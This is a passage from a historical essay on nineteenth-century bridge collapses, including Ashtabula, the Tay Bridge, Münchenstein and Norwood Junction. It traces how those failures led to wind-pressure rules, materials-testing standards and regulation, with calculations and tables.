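Charles Macdonald, in a paper for the American Society of Civil Engineers, agreed that the compression members were unsafe. He thought the collapse had begun at the second joint from the western end of the south truss, where he noticed a broken lug on one of the cast-iron blocks. An air hole took up about half of the broken surface, and somebody had shaved the lugs on these blocks from 2 inches to about 1.7.

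Gasparini and Fields (1993), in *Collapse of Ashtabula Bridge on December 29, 1876*, write that he was the only investigator to observe the flawed casting. Most of the others considered only whether the bridge could bear a static load. Gasparini and Fields conclude that the bridge very likely failed by fatigue and brittle fracture at the flaw.

Weak braces alone do not explain why the bridge fell when it did. It had held three locomotives in 1865 and fell under what the legislature's committee called an ordinary load, so something had probably got worse in between. A fatigue crack growing from the air hole is a good candidate. The hole is physical evidence of a weak point, but the crack is inferred from the hole, the years of traffic and the cold. The temperature that night was 16°F (−9°C), which would have made the cast iron more brittle. The braces may also have slipped. One engineer measured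 some of them as much as 1½ inches out of place, while another thought that none had moved since the last painting, two years earlier.

Stone denied any fault in the design and said a locomotive had derailed. The driver's account of a crack and a slow drop is evidence against a derailment, and the weak braces and flawed lug could explain the collapse without one.

The legislature's committee drafted a bill that would have given Ohio its first code for bridge design, put engineers in charge of construction, and required regular inspections by civil engineers. The legislature did not pass it. According to Gasparini and Fields, the collapse strengthened calls among engineers for independent bridge consultants and standard specifications. By 1888 a widely known specification by the engineer Theodore Cooper forbade cast iron in any part of a bridge.

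Other engineers quickly treated Ashtabula as one man's blunder. A. P. Boller wrote that any bridge expert would have condemned the design after less than five minutes' inspection. That may be true of the braces, which an expert could see, but the air hole was inside a casting hidden by the surrounding beams.

### The Tay Bridge passes its inspection

Thomas Bouch designed the Tay Bridge for the North British Railway. The bridge carried a single track for about two miles on 85 spans. He had planned brick piers, but the bedrock was much deeper than the trial borings had suggested, so he changed to lighter iron piers on masonry bases. To save the cost of a pier, he also replaced fourteen planned central spans of 200 feet with thirteen longer ones, eleven of them 245 feet long.

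These thirteen spans became known as the high girders. Ships had to pass beneath them, so the trains ran through the girders instead of along the top. Each pier under them had six cast-iron columns, and according to Dujack the iron towers were only 21 feet wide.

Cast-iron columns carry weight well, but a group of them will lean over unless braced. Bouch braced his with flat wrought-iron tie bars, which ran diagonally from the top of one column section to the bottom of the next and were bolted to lugs cast onto the columns. When wind pushed a pier sideways, the ties stretched and pulled on the lugs, so the pier's resistance to wind depended on small pieces of cast iron in tension.

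In February 1878 a Board of Trade inspector spent three days at the Tay Bridge in good weather. He used locomotives as a proof load, ran them at up to 40 miles an hour, and measured how far the girders sagged. He passed the bridge for passenger trains with a speed limit of 25 miles an hour. He wrote in his report that on another visit he would like the chance of "observing the effects of high wind" while a train was crossing. The bridge opened on 1 June 1878, and its designer, Thomas Bouch, received a knighthood the following year.

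In October 1878 Henry Noble, a bricklayer whom Bouch employed to look after the bridge, noticed some of the ties rattling. He tightened them with extra packing pieces, about a hundred by his estimate, and did not tell Bouch. This stopped the noise, but it may have fixed some of the piers in a distorted shape. Noble did report four cracked columns, which workmen bound with iron hoops. He said nobody had told him to inspect the ironwork. The Open University's *Myths persist* disputes this claim, citing Noble's reports to Bouch, which were read aloud at the later inquiry.

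Painters felt the Tay Bridge shake under trains, and a joiner estimated the sideways movement at two or three inches. A former provost of Dundee, who was an engineer, timed trains through the high girders with his pocket watch. At the speed limit they should have taken about 86 seconds, but he twice measured 50 seconds, a speed of 43 miles an hour. He complained three times to the stationmaster and then began taking the ferry when he travelled north.

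On Sunday 28 December 1879 a violent gale blew almost squarely across the Tay Bridge. A northbound train went onto the bridge at about a quarter past seven that evening. All thirteen high girders fell into the river with the train inside them, and nobody on board survived. There were 59 known victims, though the inquiry thought the train had carried about 75 people.

### The sideways force on one span

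Engineers measure wind as a pressure, in pounds per square foot of surface facing it. Bouch told the inquiry that he had made no special allowance for wind, and he could cite two pieces of official advice in support.

In October 1869 Bouch asked Colonel Yolland, the railway inspector who later investigated the Shipton accident, whether he needed to consider wind for open lattice girders with spans of up to 200 feet. Yolland wrote back three days later that the Board of Trade did not take wind into account for such spans, according to *Court of Inquiry Findings* on Tom Martin's Tay Bridge Disaster Web Pages. His advice covered girders but not tall piers, and Bouch later made the spans longer than 200 feet.

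The other came from George Airy, the astronomer. In 1873 he advised on a suspension bridge that Bouch was planning over the Firth of Forth. Airy thought that wind pressure might reach 40 pounds per square foot in places during gusts, but would average only about 10 over a 1,600-foot span. The lower average did not apply to the Tay, as Airy told the inquiry, because a single gust can cover an entire 245-foot span.

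Henry Law, the engineer who examined the ruins for the inquiry, calculated the force of a wind of 20 pounds per square foot while a train was crossing. In his report, which the Board of Trade printed, it comes to about 37 tons at the top of a pier. Each pier supported half of the span on either side, so this is the force on one whole span. It implies an effective area of

37 × 2,240 ÷ 20 = 4,144 square feet

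A solid wall as long and as high as one girder would have about 6,600 square feet, but much of the wind blew through the lattice. The force rises in proportion to the pressure, which gives these figures:

| Wind pressure, in pounds per square foot | Sideways force on one span, in tons | Force the pier must bear with a factor of safety of four, in tons |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18.5 | 74 |
| 20 | 37 | 148 |
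| 56 | 104 | 414 |

Airy's figure for wind pressure on the Forth Bridge was 10 pounds per square foot. In 1881 the official British figure became 56 pounds, and a designer who used it had to make the piers more than five times as strong against the wind.

The force acted at the top of columns 76 feet high, which gave it great leverage. Law also found that the ties holding the outermost columns were poorly angled to resist the wind, so only a little more than a third of their strength counted against it.

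### Kirkaldy breaks the lugs

Law collected undamaged lugs and ties from the bases of the fallen piers and sent them to Kirkaldy, who pulled them apart in his machine. Kirkaldy also tested bars cut from the cast-iron columns, and the bars broke at an average of 9.1 tons per square inch. The Open University uses this average to work out how strong the lugs should have been.

Each tie pulled on a bolt that passed through a pair of lugs. A bottom lug was about 4½ inches across and an inch thick, with a 1¼-inch hole, which left 3.25 square inches of iron beside the hole, or 6.5 in the pair. The ties had a working section of 1.625 square inches. Their expected load in the table is based on a strength of 20 tons per square inch, a modest figure for wrought iron.

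| Part | Expected breaking load, in tons | Measured breaking load, in tons |
|---|---|---|
| Pair of bottom lugs | 59 | 22 |
| Tie bar | 32 | about 20 |

The lugs broke at little more than a third of the load that the strength of their iron suggested. Under a load of 22 tons, the average stress in a pair was only 3.4 tons per square inch. But stress concentrates around a hole, and at the edge it can be about three times the average, or about 10 tons per square inch here, which is enough to start a crack in this iron.

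The holes made matters worse because the foundry had cast them with a taper instead of drilling them, so the bolt touched only the narrow end. An expert witness said that moulders were notorious for doing this unless someone watched them, and that he would have had the holes bored out even if someone had.

Four of the fourteen lugs in the tests were unsound. If the same proportion held throughout the bridge, the chance that any four lugs were all sound was

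(10/14)⁴ = 0.26

so about three groups of four in every four had at least one bad lug. The true proportion might have been worse, because Law could only send Kirkaldy lugs that had survived the collapse.

The columns had faults too. Some had walls half an inch thicker on one side than the other. Foundry workers had filled blowholes with a paste of beeswax, rosin, iron filings and lampblack, which looked like metal when they rubbed it with a stone. Bouch had spent more than £9,000 on inspection during construction, but he could not produce a witness who had inspected the castings for him.

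### The court of inquiry

Henry Rothery, a lawyer and the Commissioner of Wrecks, presided over the court. The other two members were Yolland and William Barlow, the president of the Institution of Civil Engineers. The court reported on 30 June 1880, according to The Courier's *The Tay Rail Bridge disaster report published 140 years ago*.

The Tay Bridge investigators agreed on most of the facts. The foundations and girders were sound, and the iron itself was fairly good. The cross-bracing and its fastenings were too weak for a heavy gale, the workmanship in the piers was poor, and nobody had properly supervised the foundry or the finished bridge. Trains had often broken the speed limit.

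Yolland and Barlow, who thought that assigning blame was outside their remit, wrote a short report in which they blamed nobody. Rothery wrote a longer one, in which he called the bridge "badly designed, badly constructed and badly maintained" and held Bouch mainly responsible. The Spectator's *The Tay Bridge Reports* observed in July 1880 that the members agreed on their conclusions but disagreed about which facts to mention. Yolland was also judging a bridge on which he had given advice about wind, and the legal writer Robert Shiels has argued that this made the inquiry procedurally unsound.

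Bouch believed that a derailed carriage had struck the girders and brought them down. Robert Stephenson and Amasa Stone had also blamed derailments for the collapse of their bridges, and Bouch's evidence was no better than theirs. He said the collision had torn a footboard from the carriage's eastern side, but the carriage had never had one there. The scrape marks on the girders did not match the height of the carriage roofs. The railway's locomotive engineer found none of the bruises that a derailment should have left on the wheels. Law calculated that it would take a wind pressure of more than 40 pounds per square foot to blow over even the lightest carriage, although the Open University notes another estimate of 28.5.

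### Whether the wind was enough

Nobody measured the wind at Dundee that night. One modern estimate puts the gusts at about 80 miles an hour. George Stokes, the mathematician who had worked on moving loads, told the inquiry that a 60-mile-an-hour wind exerts a pressure of between 12.5 and 18 pounds per square foot. Pressure rises with the square of the speed, so at 80 miles an hour his range becomes 22 to 32 pounds per square foot.

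William Pole, who advised Bouch's side, calculated that a wind pressure of 20 pounds per square foot would load the ties to about half their breaking strength, so they should have broken at about 40 pounds. On that basis, the gale would have loaded well-made bracing to between 55 and 80 per cent of its strength, and the bridge should have stood, with very little margin.

Law thought the bracing must have been weaker than this. He and Pole had both calculated that a wind of a little over 30 pounds would tip a pier over in one piece if no bolts held it down. But the position of the wreckage showed that the piers had broken up before they fell. Two of them had snapped partway up, where the wind has less leverage than at the base. Loose ties would explain this, because the tight ones have to carry the whole load until the pier moves far enough to tighten the rest.

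In *Forensic engineering* (2002), Peter Lewis, who had studied the Dee girders, and Ken Reynolds re-examined the Tay Bridge collapse using the inquiry's 700-page report and high-resolution scans of more than fifty photographs. According to the Open University's *Questions remain and myths persist*, some of the broken lugs in the enlarged pictures appear to show traces of slow crack growth. On this account, each train rocked the piers and lengthened fatigue cracks in the lugs, and the bridge would eventually have fallen even without a storm.

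Fatigue is a plausible mechanism. Wöhler had shown how much a sharp corner shortens the life of iron under repeated loads, and Yolland had seen tyres break from their bolt holes. Yet his report on the Tay does not mention fatigue, as the Open University's *Further investigation is possible* points out, and that paper treats fatigue there as unproven. Kirkaldy seems to have left no record of the lugs' fracture surfaces, and his broken samples apparently went for scrap in 1940.

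Fatigue is also not needed to explain the collapse. The tapered holes, unsound lugs and slack ties could account for the missing strength, and a gust somewhat stronger than 80 miles an hour would have brought the bridge down with less weakening from these defects. Wind on a perfectly built version of Bouch's design is the least likely explanation, because Law and Pole both calculated that such a bridge would not have failed in this way.

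### What the locomotives did not test

The inspector in 1878 wanted to know whether the girders could carry trains. They could, and they were among the few parts that the court found no fault with. By Law's figures, the bridge and a train together put a stress of 1.84 tons per square inch on the largest columns. Cast iron of this quality could have borne about 50 tons per square inch in compression. The locomotives tested the piers in compression, where they had more than twenty times the strength they needed, and put little load on the ties and lugs that would have to resist the wind.

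An inspector could not arrange to test the bridge in a gale, but he could have asked for test results for the lugs. Kirkaldy had tested some of the bridge's wrought iron at the design stage, but nobody asked him to test the castings. Pulling a few lugs apart before the bridge opened would have shown that they failed at 22 tons instead of 59. Noble could later have checked for fatigue cracks by rubbing the lugs with fine chalk, which makes hairline cracks visible.

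The weakness was hard to see even for people looking for a cause. *The Engineer*'s "January 1880 the aftermath of the Tay Bridge disaster" reports that the journal's first analysis, in January 1880, found no obvious fault and expressed confidence in the cross-bracing.

At Ashtabula, the three locomotives had at least loaded the parts that later failed. But they did so only once, when the bridge was new, so the test could not show how eleven years of traffic would affect a flawed casting.

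A load test could still reveal that a bridge was weak under load. In 1880 engineers tested another of Bouch's viaducts, over the South Esk at Montrose, with standing and moving loads for 36 hours. The structure became badly distorted, and they declared eight of its piers unsafe. The railway had to rebuild the viaduct before opening the line.

### Fifty-six pounds per square foot

Yolland and Barlow found that neither the Board of Trade nor the engineering profession had a settled rule on wind pressure, and recommended that the Board make one. Rothery wanted engineers to agree on a figure themselves. French engineers already used 55 pounds per square foot and Americans 50. The British witnesses had given figures ranging from 20, from Pole, to 50, which Law took from Rankine.

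The Board appointed a committee of five, including Yolland, Barlow and Stokes. Hansard shows that it existed by July 1880 and had still not reported on 3 June 1881. Observatories usually recorded how many miles of wind passed in an hour, but a bridge has to survive the strongest gust within that hour. The committee compared the two in records from Bidston, near Liverpool, and found that in high winds

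greatest pressure = (miles of wind in the hour)² ÷ 100

with the pressure in pounds per square foot. An hour in which 75 miles of wind passes therefore gives a greatest pressure of about 56 pounds. The committee recommended that figure for railway bridges, with a factor of safety of four for the ironwork. A factor of two was enough where only the structure's weight kept it from tipping over.

The rule set the load but did not cover the quality of the lugs. A designer could allow for 56 pounds and still receive columns with tapered holes and wax in the blowholes. Yolland addressed part of this problem after the South Esk tests by saying that the Board should no longer approve piers with cast-iron columns of that size.

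The Forth Bridge was the first major test of the new figure for wind pressure. After the railways dropped Bouch's suspension bridge, John Fowler and Benjamin Baker designed a steel bridge for the same crossing, with two main spans of 1,700 feet. They had to allow for 56 pounds per square foot, where Airy had once thought 10 enough for a span of nearly this length. To help the bridge resist the wind, they made it 120 feet wide at the piers and only 32 feet wide at the centre of the spans.

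Baker had told the Tay inquiry that he doubted the high figures for wind pressure, and he measured the wind during construction of the Forth Bridge. His results showed that meteorologists had been overestimating the pressure. Small gauges record the peak of a gust, but the average pressure on a large surface is considerably lower. The bridge opened on 4 March 1890 and was probably stronger against the wind than it needed to be.

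## Standard tests, public laboratories and law, 1871 to 1914

A buyer could compare Kirkaldy's certificates because he broke every sample in his own works. But two honest testers using different machines and samples could pull apart pieces of the same steel and disagree about whether it met the contract.

### Same steel, different results

Elongation is the easiest case to follow. A bar's even stretch grows with the distance between the tester's marks (the gauge length), while the neck adds a fixed amount that depends on the bar's thickness.

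Suppose that a mild steel stretches evenly by 16 per cent, and that the neck then adds 14 millimetres in a round bar 20 millimetres thick. In a bar half as thick, the neck is half as long and adds 7 millimetres. These are the elongations that testers would report:

| Bar diameter, mm | Gauge length, mm | Even stretch, mm | Extra at the neck, mm | Elongation, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 8 | 14 | 44 |
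| 20 | 100 | 16 | 14 | 30 |
| 20 | 200 | 32 | 14 | 23 |
| 10 | 200 | 32 | 7 | 19.5 |
| 10 | 100 | 16 | 7 | 23 |

If the contract requires 20 per cent elongation over 200 millimetres, the buyer will accept this steel as a thick bar and reject it as a thin one. A seller who can choose the gauge length can advertise 44 per cent.

The remedy is to set the marks in proportion to the bar. Johann Bauschinger, a professor in Munich, led a series of conferences on testing from 1884 that adopted this solution. Bauschinger, in *Resolutions of the Conventions held at Munich, Dresden, Berlin, and Vienna*, gives the rule as

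gauge length = 11.3 × √(cross-sectional area)

The 11.3 comes from a bar 20 millimetres thick with marks 200 millimetres apart, which testers in several countries already used. For a bar 10 millimetres thick, the formula gives a distance of 100 millimetres between the marks, and both bars in the table then show 23 per cent.

The result also depends on where the bar breaks. If it breaks close to one of the marks, part of the neck lies outside them and the tester misses some of the stretch. The conferences wanted testers to reject any bar that broke outside the middle third, unless they had scratched a line at every centimetre beforehand. With those lines, they could measure the matching centimetres on the long side of the break in place of the missing ones on the short side.

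Machines differed in how they gripped the sample. A pull that is slightly off centre bends the bar as well as stretching it. In a round bar that is still elastic, the stress on one side exceeds the average by a fraction equal to eight times the offset divided by the diameter, so an offset of one millimetre in a 20-millimetre bar adds 40 per cent. That side passes its elastic limit early, and the tester records too low a limit. The conferences recommended spherical bearings, which let a round bar align with the pull, and ruled out toothed wedges that cut into the metal.

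Testers also needed to agree on what the elastic limit was. A bar under increasing load first stops stretching in proportion to the load, then suddenly stretches a great deal at a somewhat higher load. The conferences distinguished the first point, the elastic limit, from the second, the yield point, and asked testers to record both.

The first is hard to find because the stretches are so small. TUM's *Bauschinger, Johann (1834-1893)*, a biographical page from the Technical University of Munich, credits him with introducing a mirror method for measuring them. A small roller pressed against the bar turns as the bar stretches, and a mirror turns with it. The observer looks through a telescope at the reflection of a distant scale. With a roller 5 millimetres in radius and a scale 2.5 metres away, the reading moves

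2 × 2,500 ÷ 5 = 1,000

times as far as the bar stretches. (The 2 is there because a reflection turns through twice the angle of the mirror.) A tester with such an instrument can detect a departure from proportion that a tester with a pair of dividers would miss, and so reports a lower limit for the same steel.

Bauschinger also found that a metal's elastic limit depends on how the metal has been loaded before. A bar stretched past its elastic limit will stay elastic up to a higher load the next time it is pulled, but only up to a lower load if it is compressed. Engineers call this the Bauschinger effect.

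Loading speed mattered less than people had feared. Fischer and Hartig had shown that how long a test takes affects the measured strength. But after Bauschinger ran further experiments, the conferences decided that there was not enough reason to fix a speed for iron, copper or bronze.

### Public laboratories

Much of this work came from laboratories that governments or public colleges paid for. In 1871 the Prussian state opened one in Berlin, where Spangenberg continued Wöhler's experiments on repeated loads. BAM, the German federal institute that grew out of this laboratory and several other bodies, traces its history to the first strength tests done in the public interest. Adolf Martens took charge of the Berlin laboratory in 1884, according to *Investigators of Materials of Construction* (1912), an article in the trade journal *The Iron Age*. He had designed railway bridges and had been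 examining the structure of iron under a microscope since about 1875.

Bauschinger's laboratory belonged to the technical college in Munich. Its reports appeared from 1873 to 1895, the last of them after his death. Bauschinger had been publishing for 18 years when Kirkaldy's main collection of results appeared in 1891, which supports Unwin's view of public institutions.

The Zurich laboratory began in 1880 in the cellars of the federal polytechnic, led by Ludwig von Tetmajer, a professor of building materials. According to Empa, the Swiss institute it later became, the laboratory at first mainly tested materials for the national exhibition of 1883.

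In 1875, after engineers had pressed for a testing programme, the United States government appointed a board to test iron and steel. Albert Emery built the board a large testing machine, which went to the Watertown Arsenal in Massachusetts. The Ashtabula bridge disaster cannot have prompted the board's appointment, because the bridge fell later.

Accidents influenced the Berlin laboratory more than the others, because broken axles had led Wöhler to begin his experiments. Laboratories elsewhere came about mainly because professors wanted to study materials and governments were willing to pay them.

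### Bauschinger's conferences

German industry had written some common rules before 1884. The cement manufacturers adopted rules for supplying and testing Portland cement in 1876, and in 1879 the association of German railways recommended specifications for axles, tyres and rails. Bauschinger thought both came from too narrow a group. Only sellers had written the cement rules and only buyers the railway specifications, and critics said each side had looked after its own interests. Both documents set pass marks as well as test methods.

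The 1884 meeting in Munich brought together representatives of all the technical professions. It set no pass marks, which probably made agreement easier, since a steelmaker could accept a rule about gauge length without promising any particular elongation. Further conferences followed in Dresden in 1886, Berlin in 1890 and Vienna in 1893, and committees worked on the unsettled questions between meetings. The first delegates came from Germany and a few nearby countries, but later ones came from as far away as Spain and the United States.

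Their general principle was to test a material under the kind of load it would carry in use, because nobody could yet predict one property from another. Iron and steel for bridges therefore needed a tensile test and a bending test, in which a machine slowly bent the sample, hot and cold, round a bar 25 millimetres thick.

Tetmajer had found that on Finnish, Swiss and French railways, the results of tensile tests did not match how well rails lasted in service. One reason was that trains strike rails as well as press on them. Another was that testers cut their samples from the middle of the rail's head, while the outer layers take the greatest stress and, in some steels, contain the dangerous blowholes. The Munich delegates agreed almost unanimously that tensile tests alone were not enough for rails. The conferences gave more importance to a test in which a heavy hammer was dropped onto a whole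 rail.

Drop-test equipment needs as much care as tensile-test equipment. The energy of the blow is the hammer's weight times the height of its fall, so a 1,000-kilogram hammer falling six metres delivers six tonne-metres. But friction in the guides reduces the blow, and a light anvil absorbs some of it. The rules therefore required an anvil at least ten times as heavy as the hammer, and no machine could lose more than 2 per cent of its useful work to friction. Owners could compare two machines by using each to strike copper cylinders of a standard size and seeing how much the cylinders flattened.

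None of the tests the conferences prescribed for bridge iron or axles measured fatigue, although Wöhler had finished his experiments on it in 1870. According to *Investigators of Materials of Construction*, the resistance of metals to alternating stresses was still among the problems before the conferences' successor body in 1912. The delegates also couldn't explain why mild steel occasionally broke unexpectedly. Testers found nothing wrong with pieces from beside the break, and the delegates asked anyone with such a failure to send them the metal.

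They also wanted a quick, harmless test for every piece in a delivery, instead of a destructive test on a few. Makers of chains and boiler tubes had long tested this way. The only large trial on axles was at Witkowitz in Austria, where the works had recently given up the method.

The first conference had resolved that discussion should be free and that resolutions should not be binding, and later meetings could reopen any question. The delegates wanted methods that could change as the materials changed. Brunel had warned the royal commission in the 1840s that a fixed rule can stay in force after the knowledge behind it is out of date.

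In September 1895, a meeting in Zurich turned the conferences into the International Association for Testing Materials, with Tetmajer as president. Its resolutions needed a three-quarters majority but were still not binding. Some governments took up the work themselves. The French president had set up a national commission on testing methods in 1891, and in 1896 the US Army's chief engineer asked for 300 copies of the conference resolutions in English.

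### Buyers, steelmakers and the American standards

To decide whether to accept a delivery, a buyer needed an acceptance specification, which set pass marks, as well as a test method. Large buyers wrote their own specifications. According to *Rapport de M. E. Cornut*, the French railway companies and the services of the French state, including the navy and the artillery, had specifications for iron and steel.

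In New South Wales, for example, engineers required bridge steel to break at between 27 and 31 tons per square inch, with an elastic limit of half that and an elongation of 20 per cent. An upper limit on strength makes sense because very strong steel is often brittle, as Kirkaldy's tool steel was. The engineers later revised these figures, by agreement with the local steelmaker, to bring them closer to those of the British Engineering Standards Committee.

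A steelworks with twenty customers might have to meet twenty different specifications. American makers also resisted specifications because they feared that strict tests would give customers an excuse to reject deliveries. ASTM International, the standards body that grew out of this dispute, describes how it began on the Pennsylvania Railroad.

The railroad's chemist, Charles Dudley, reported in 1878 that mild steel rails lasted longer than hard steel rails, and recommended a formula for them. Steelmakers disputed his findings and said his formula would raise their costs. Dudley later recalled that steelmakers often told the railroads to take the rails on offer or go without.

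He concluded that a good specification needed both the maker's knowledge of how steel behaved in the works and the railroad's knowledge of how it behaved under trains. He therefore proposed committees in which both sides would go through every clause. Many of the first meetings failed. ASTM International (2016) quotes a later description of what he was looking for: "a neutral party to arbitrate the divergent views of producer and consumer".

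On 16 June 1898, seventy people met in Philadelphia and formed the American section of the International Association. Most of its members worked for or with the railways. By 1901 its steel committee had written a specification for bridge steel and put it to a members' vote. The parent association wanted to limit the size of the section's committees and left the writing of specifications to other societies. In 1902 the Americans broke away as the American Society for Testing Materials, with Dudley as president. The new society's first standard was for steel rails.

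Its rules were meant to stop suppliers from taking over. Suppliers could not outnumber buyers on a committee or chair one. From 1908, two-thirds of a committee had to approve a draft before it went to the annual meeting, where the members could amend it before voting. The committee had to consider the objections of those who voted against the draft, but could overrule them for good cause.

Membership grew from 168 in 1902 to 1,687 in 1914. The bridge-steel specification, much revised, lasted until 1967. ASTM International also credits the standards with safer railways and a sharp fall in imports of British rails. But it is judging its own work, and the American steel industry was growing rapidly behind high tariffs in the same years, so it is hard to tell how much the standards contributed.

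These standards began with a buyer, and the engineering profession turned them into a common system. They were voluntary, and bound a steelmaker only when a customer wrote them into a contract. The customer could then refuse steel that did not meet them. American manufacturers and engineers opposed giving the National Bureau of Standards, founded in 1901, the power to write and enforce specifications. Boilers later became an exception when some American states made rules for them compulsory.

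### Steel at six and a half tons

The Board of Trade's limit of five tons per square inch was set for iron, so a British designer gained little by using a stronger metal. In 1877 the Board accepted a separate limit for steel. The committee responsible for it consisted of the engineer John Hawkshaw and two men who later sat on the Tay Bridge inquiry, Barlow and Yolland.

*Bearing Strength*, an old handbook page, explains the committee's reasoning. Iron broke at about 20 tons, and the Board allowed a quarter of that. The committee thought it very safe to assume that steel would break at 26 tons, which gave a limit of 6.5 tons. The limit applied to the stress from the greatest load together with the weight of the bridge itself.

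A tie bar carrying 50 tons needed 10 square inches of iron under the old limit, and 7.7 square inches of steel under the new one. The saving is greatest in a very long bridge, where most of the load is the bridge's own weight. The Forth Bridge would have been much heavier in iron, and might have been impossible to build.

The rule came about because engineers wanted to use a better material that was getting cheaper and the state's existing limit hindered them, not because of a collapse. The 26-ton figure was also cautious, since the weakest steel in Kirkaldy's earlier list had broken at over 31 tons.

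The rule covered only calculated stress. To know whether a delivery was as strong as the committee had assumed, somebody still had to break samples of it, and the contract between the railway and the steelmaker set the pass marks for those tests. Fidler also wanted the iron for a bridge to be uniform, because very good metal in one part does not help if another part fails first.

### Münchenstein and the Swiss ordinance

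On 14 June 1891, a railway bridge over the river Birs at Münchenstein, near Basel, collapsed under a train weighing 300 tonnes. ITJ's *Switzerland's worst railway accident* (2021) reports 73 dead and 171 injured. Gustave Eiffel had designed the bridge in 1875, and a flood had damaged it ten years before the accident.

The Münchenstein bridge was light. It weighed 1.2 tonnes per metre with a span of 42 metres, while a 25-metre Swiss bridge of 1856 weighed 1.73 tonnes per metre. These figures come from *Rapport sur les épreuves de charge jusqu'à rupture de l'ancien pont* (1895), by the Swiss government's posts and railways department (Département fédéral suisse des postes et des chemins de fer). The department's engineers admitted that Swiss designers had often aimed for lightness and had used new types of bridge with faulty details.

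Tetmajer investigated the collapse and found a problem with the standard formula for bars in compression, which the mathematician Leonhard Euler had worked out in the eighteenth century. It gives the load at which a bar bows sideways. For a solid round bar of wrought iron, free to turn at both ends, with Tate's figure for the stiffness of the metal, it comes to

buckling stress = 6,860 ÷ (length ÷ diameter)²

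in tons per square inch. A bar 50 diameters long buckles at 2.7 tons and one 25 diameters long at 11 tons, which is reasonable. But for a bar 12 diameters long, the formula gives 48 tons, and wrought iron starts to give way at about 13. The formula assumes that the metal stays elastic, and a short, thick bar yields long before it reaches the calculated load. According to Empa, Tetmajer showed that engineers had to correct the formula for sturdy bars like those at Münchenstein.

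The Swiss government issued an ordinance on 19 August 1892, fourteen months after the accident. Its title, *Verordnung betreffend Berechnung und Prüfung der eisernen Brücken- und Dachconstructionen*, refers to both the calculation and the testing of iron bridges and roofs on Swiss railways. The ordinance gave engineers a single basis for calculating bridges, and they began to recheck every railway bridge in the country. By 1895 they had strengthened several and replaced a few as a result.

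They were able to check the calculations on one of the bridges they replaced, a 48-metre span at Wolhusen dating from 1874. In a load test in 1875, the more heavily loaded girder sagged by 33 millimetres under a standing train. In 1891 it sagged by 30 millimetres under a slightly heavier load, so there was no sign in these figures that the bridge was getting weaker. But its cross-girders were badly designed and had needed repairs, and the railway now had to allow for locomotives of 80 tonnes. The original calculations had apparently left out the wind and the sideways push of trains on the curved track.

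After an old bridge was replaced in 1893, engineers moved it to the riverbank and loaded it until it broke. Designers aimed for a factor of safety of four or five, but hardly anyone had broken a whole bridge to check it. The usual calculations hold only while the metal is elastic. A one-metre iron bar stretches by at most 0.8 millimetres in that range, but by more than 80 millimetres before it breaks. An ordinary load test cannot safely approach the breaking point. In July 1894, a 50-metre steel bridge in Friuli, in north-eastern Italy, collapsed under an excessive test load and killed its builder.

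During the load test of the bridge at Wolhusen, a bar in compression buckled. The engineers found no hidden damage in the bridge, and the Département fédéral concluded that the buckling confirmed the usual method of calculation. The test did not reproduce the effects of a moving train, because the weights stood still and caused no vibration.

The Swiss ordinance is the clearest example in this history of a disaster followed by binding rules on bridge strength. Austria's trade ministry had also issued an ordinance on railway bridge loads, in 1887, and the Preußische Staatseisenbahnverwaltung's *Vorschriften für die Ueberwachung und Prüfung der Brücken mit eisernem Ueberbau* required the Prussian state railways to inspect and test their iron bridges from 1 April 1895. A new ordinance replaced the Swiss one on 7 July 1913, according to the title of *Die neue Verordnung betreffend Berechnung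 und Untersuchung der eisernen Brücken und Hochbauten* (1913).

### Norwood Junction

On 1 May 1891, six weeks before Münchenstein, a cast-iron girder broke under an express from Brighton as the train crossed the bridge over Portland Road at Norwood Junction in south London. Nobody died. The rear brake-van hung over the street by its coupling, according to *1st May 1891*, an account based on the official report.

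Engineers could blame the Dee collapse on an unusually long girder made in three pieces. The girder at Norwood was plain and only 20 feet long, and engineers had thought such girders safe at that length. By 1891, a railway could also replace one with a wrought iron or steel girder at moderate cost.

Major-General Hutchinson, who had approved the Tay Bridge in 1878, investigated the accident for the Board of Trade. The Brighton company had its consulting engineer, John Fowler, examine all its cast-iron bridges. The Bluebell Railway Museum calls his findings damning. Hansard shows that Parliament received his report on 18 June, seven weeks after the accident.

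Members of Parliament wanted to go further. Francis Channing planned to ask the Board to use an act of 1888 to make the company report the tested breaking weight of the girders in its other bridges (Hansard for 19 June). Four days later, T. H. Bolton asked the minister to consider changing the law so that railway companies would feel more responsibility towards passengers (Hansard).

The Board had sent every railway company a circular about bridges in 1885, but the circular could not force them to replace girders. Inspectors could not use their power under the act of 1842 either, because it applied only before a line opened. The pressure to remove the girders came from the accident, the Board's correspondence and the companies' own engineers. Railway Magazine's *Norwood Junction Accident, LB&SCR in 1891* (1936) credits the accident, which happened 44 years after the Dee collapse, with the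 examination and renewal of many cast-iron bridges.

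## How long the delay between failure and rule lasted

The Swiss government issued an ordinance on railway bridges fourteen months after the Münchenstein collapse. Britain's railways began removing cast-iron girders systematically 44 years after the Dee collapse, without any new law. The Swiss figure measures the time until the government issued a rule, while the British figure measures the time until the companies acted.

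The regulatory lag is the time from a specific failure to a specific rule. Its length depends heavily on where the counting starts and stops, so it helps to divide the history into five intervals. The first runs from the first use of a design to its first fatal failure, and the second from that failure to an official report. The other three are the time engineers take to agree on a test or limit, the time the state takes to make it binding, and the time most owners take to comply.

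| Bridge | First use to failure | Failure to report | Report to agreed limit | Limit to binding rule | Rule to compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dee, 1847 | About 8 years from the first trussed girder | 22 days | About 2 years | No law on girders | No law; systematic removal began 44 years after the collapse |
| Ashtabula, 1876 | 11 years | At least 68 days | About 11 years | Ohio's bill failed | No law |
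| Tay, 1879 | 19 months | 6 months | About a year | Same year | 9 years to the first major bridge |
| Münchenstein, 1891 | 16 years | Under 14 months | Came with the ordinance | 14 months from the collapse | Checks still under way after 3 years |

The agreed limits in the table are the royal commission's one-sixth of the breaking load, Cooper's ban on cast iron, and the wind pressure of 56 pounds per square foot. All three are rules for designing bridges. Tests of the metal itself developed separately, on a timetable set mostly by buyers.

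The delay after the Dee collapse ranges from three weeks to 44 years, depending on the endpoint used. The shortest figure is for the first official report. The Board of Trade had a limit on stress in iron bridges by 1864, at most 17 years after the collapse, but the limit did not require anyone to remove old girders.

The length of the delay depends just as much on the starting point. The Swiss ordinance came soon after the collapse at Münchenstein, but at least 36 years after Swiss railways began using iron bridges, which they had done by 1856.

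### Armagh: 79 days

The British Parliament passed its fastest railway law of the period after an accident that did not involve a bridge. On 12 June 1889, a train carrying about 940 passengers on a Sunday school excursion stalled on a hill outside Armagh, in Ireland. The crew decided to divide the train and take the front part on to the next station.

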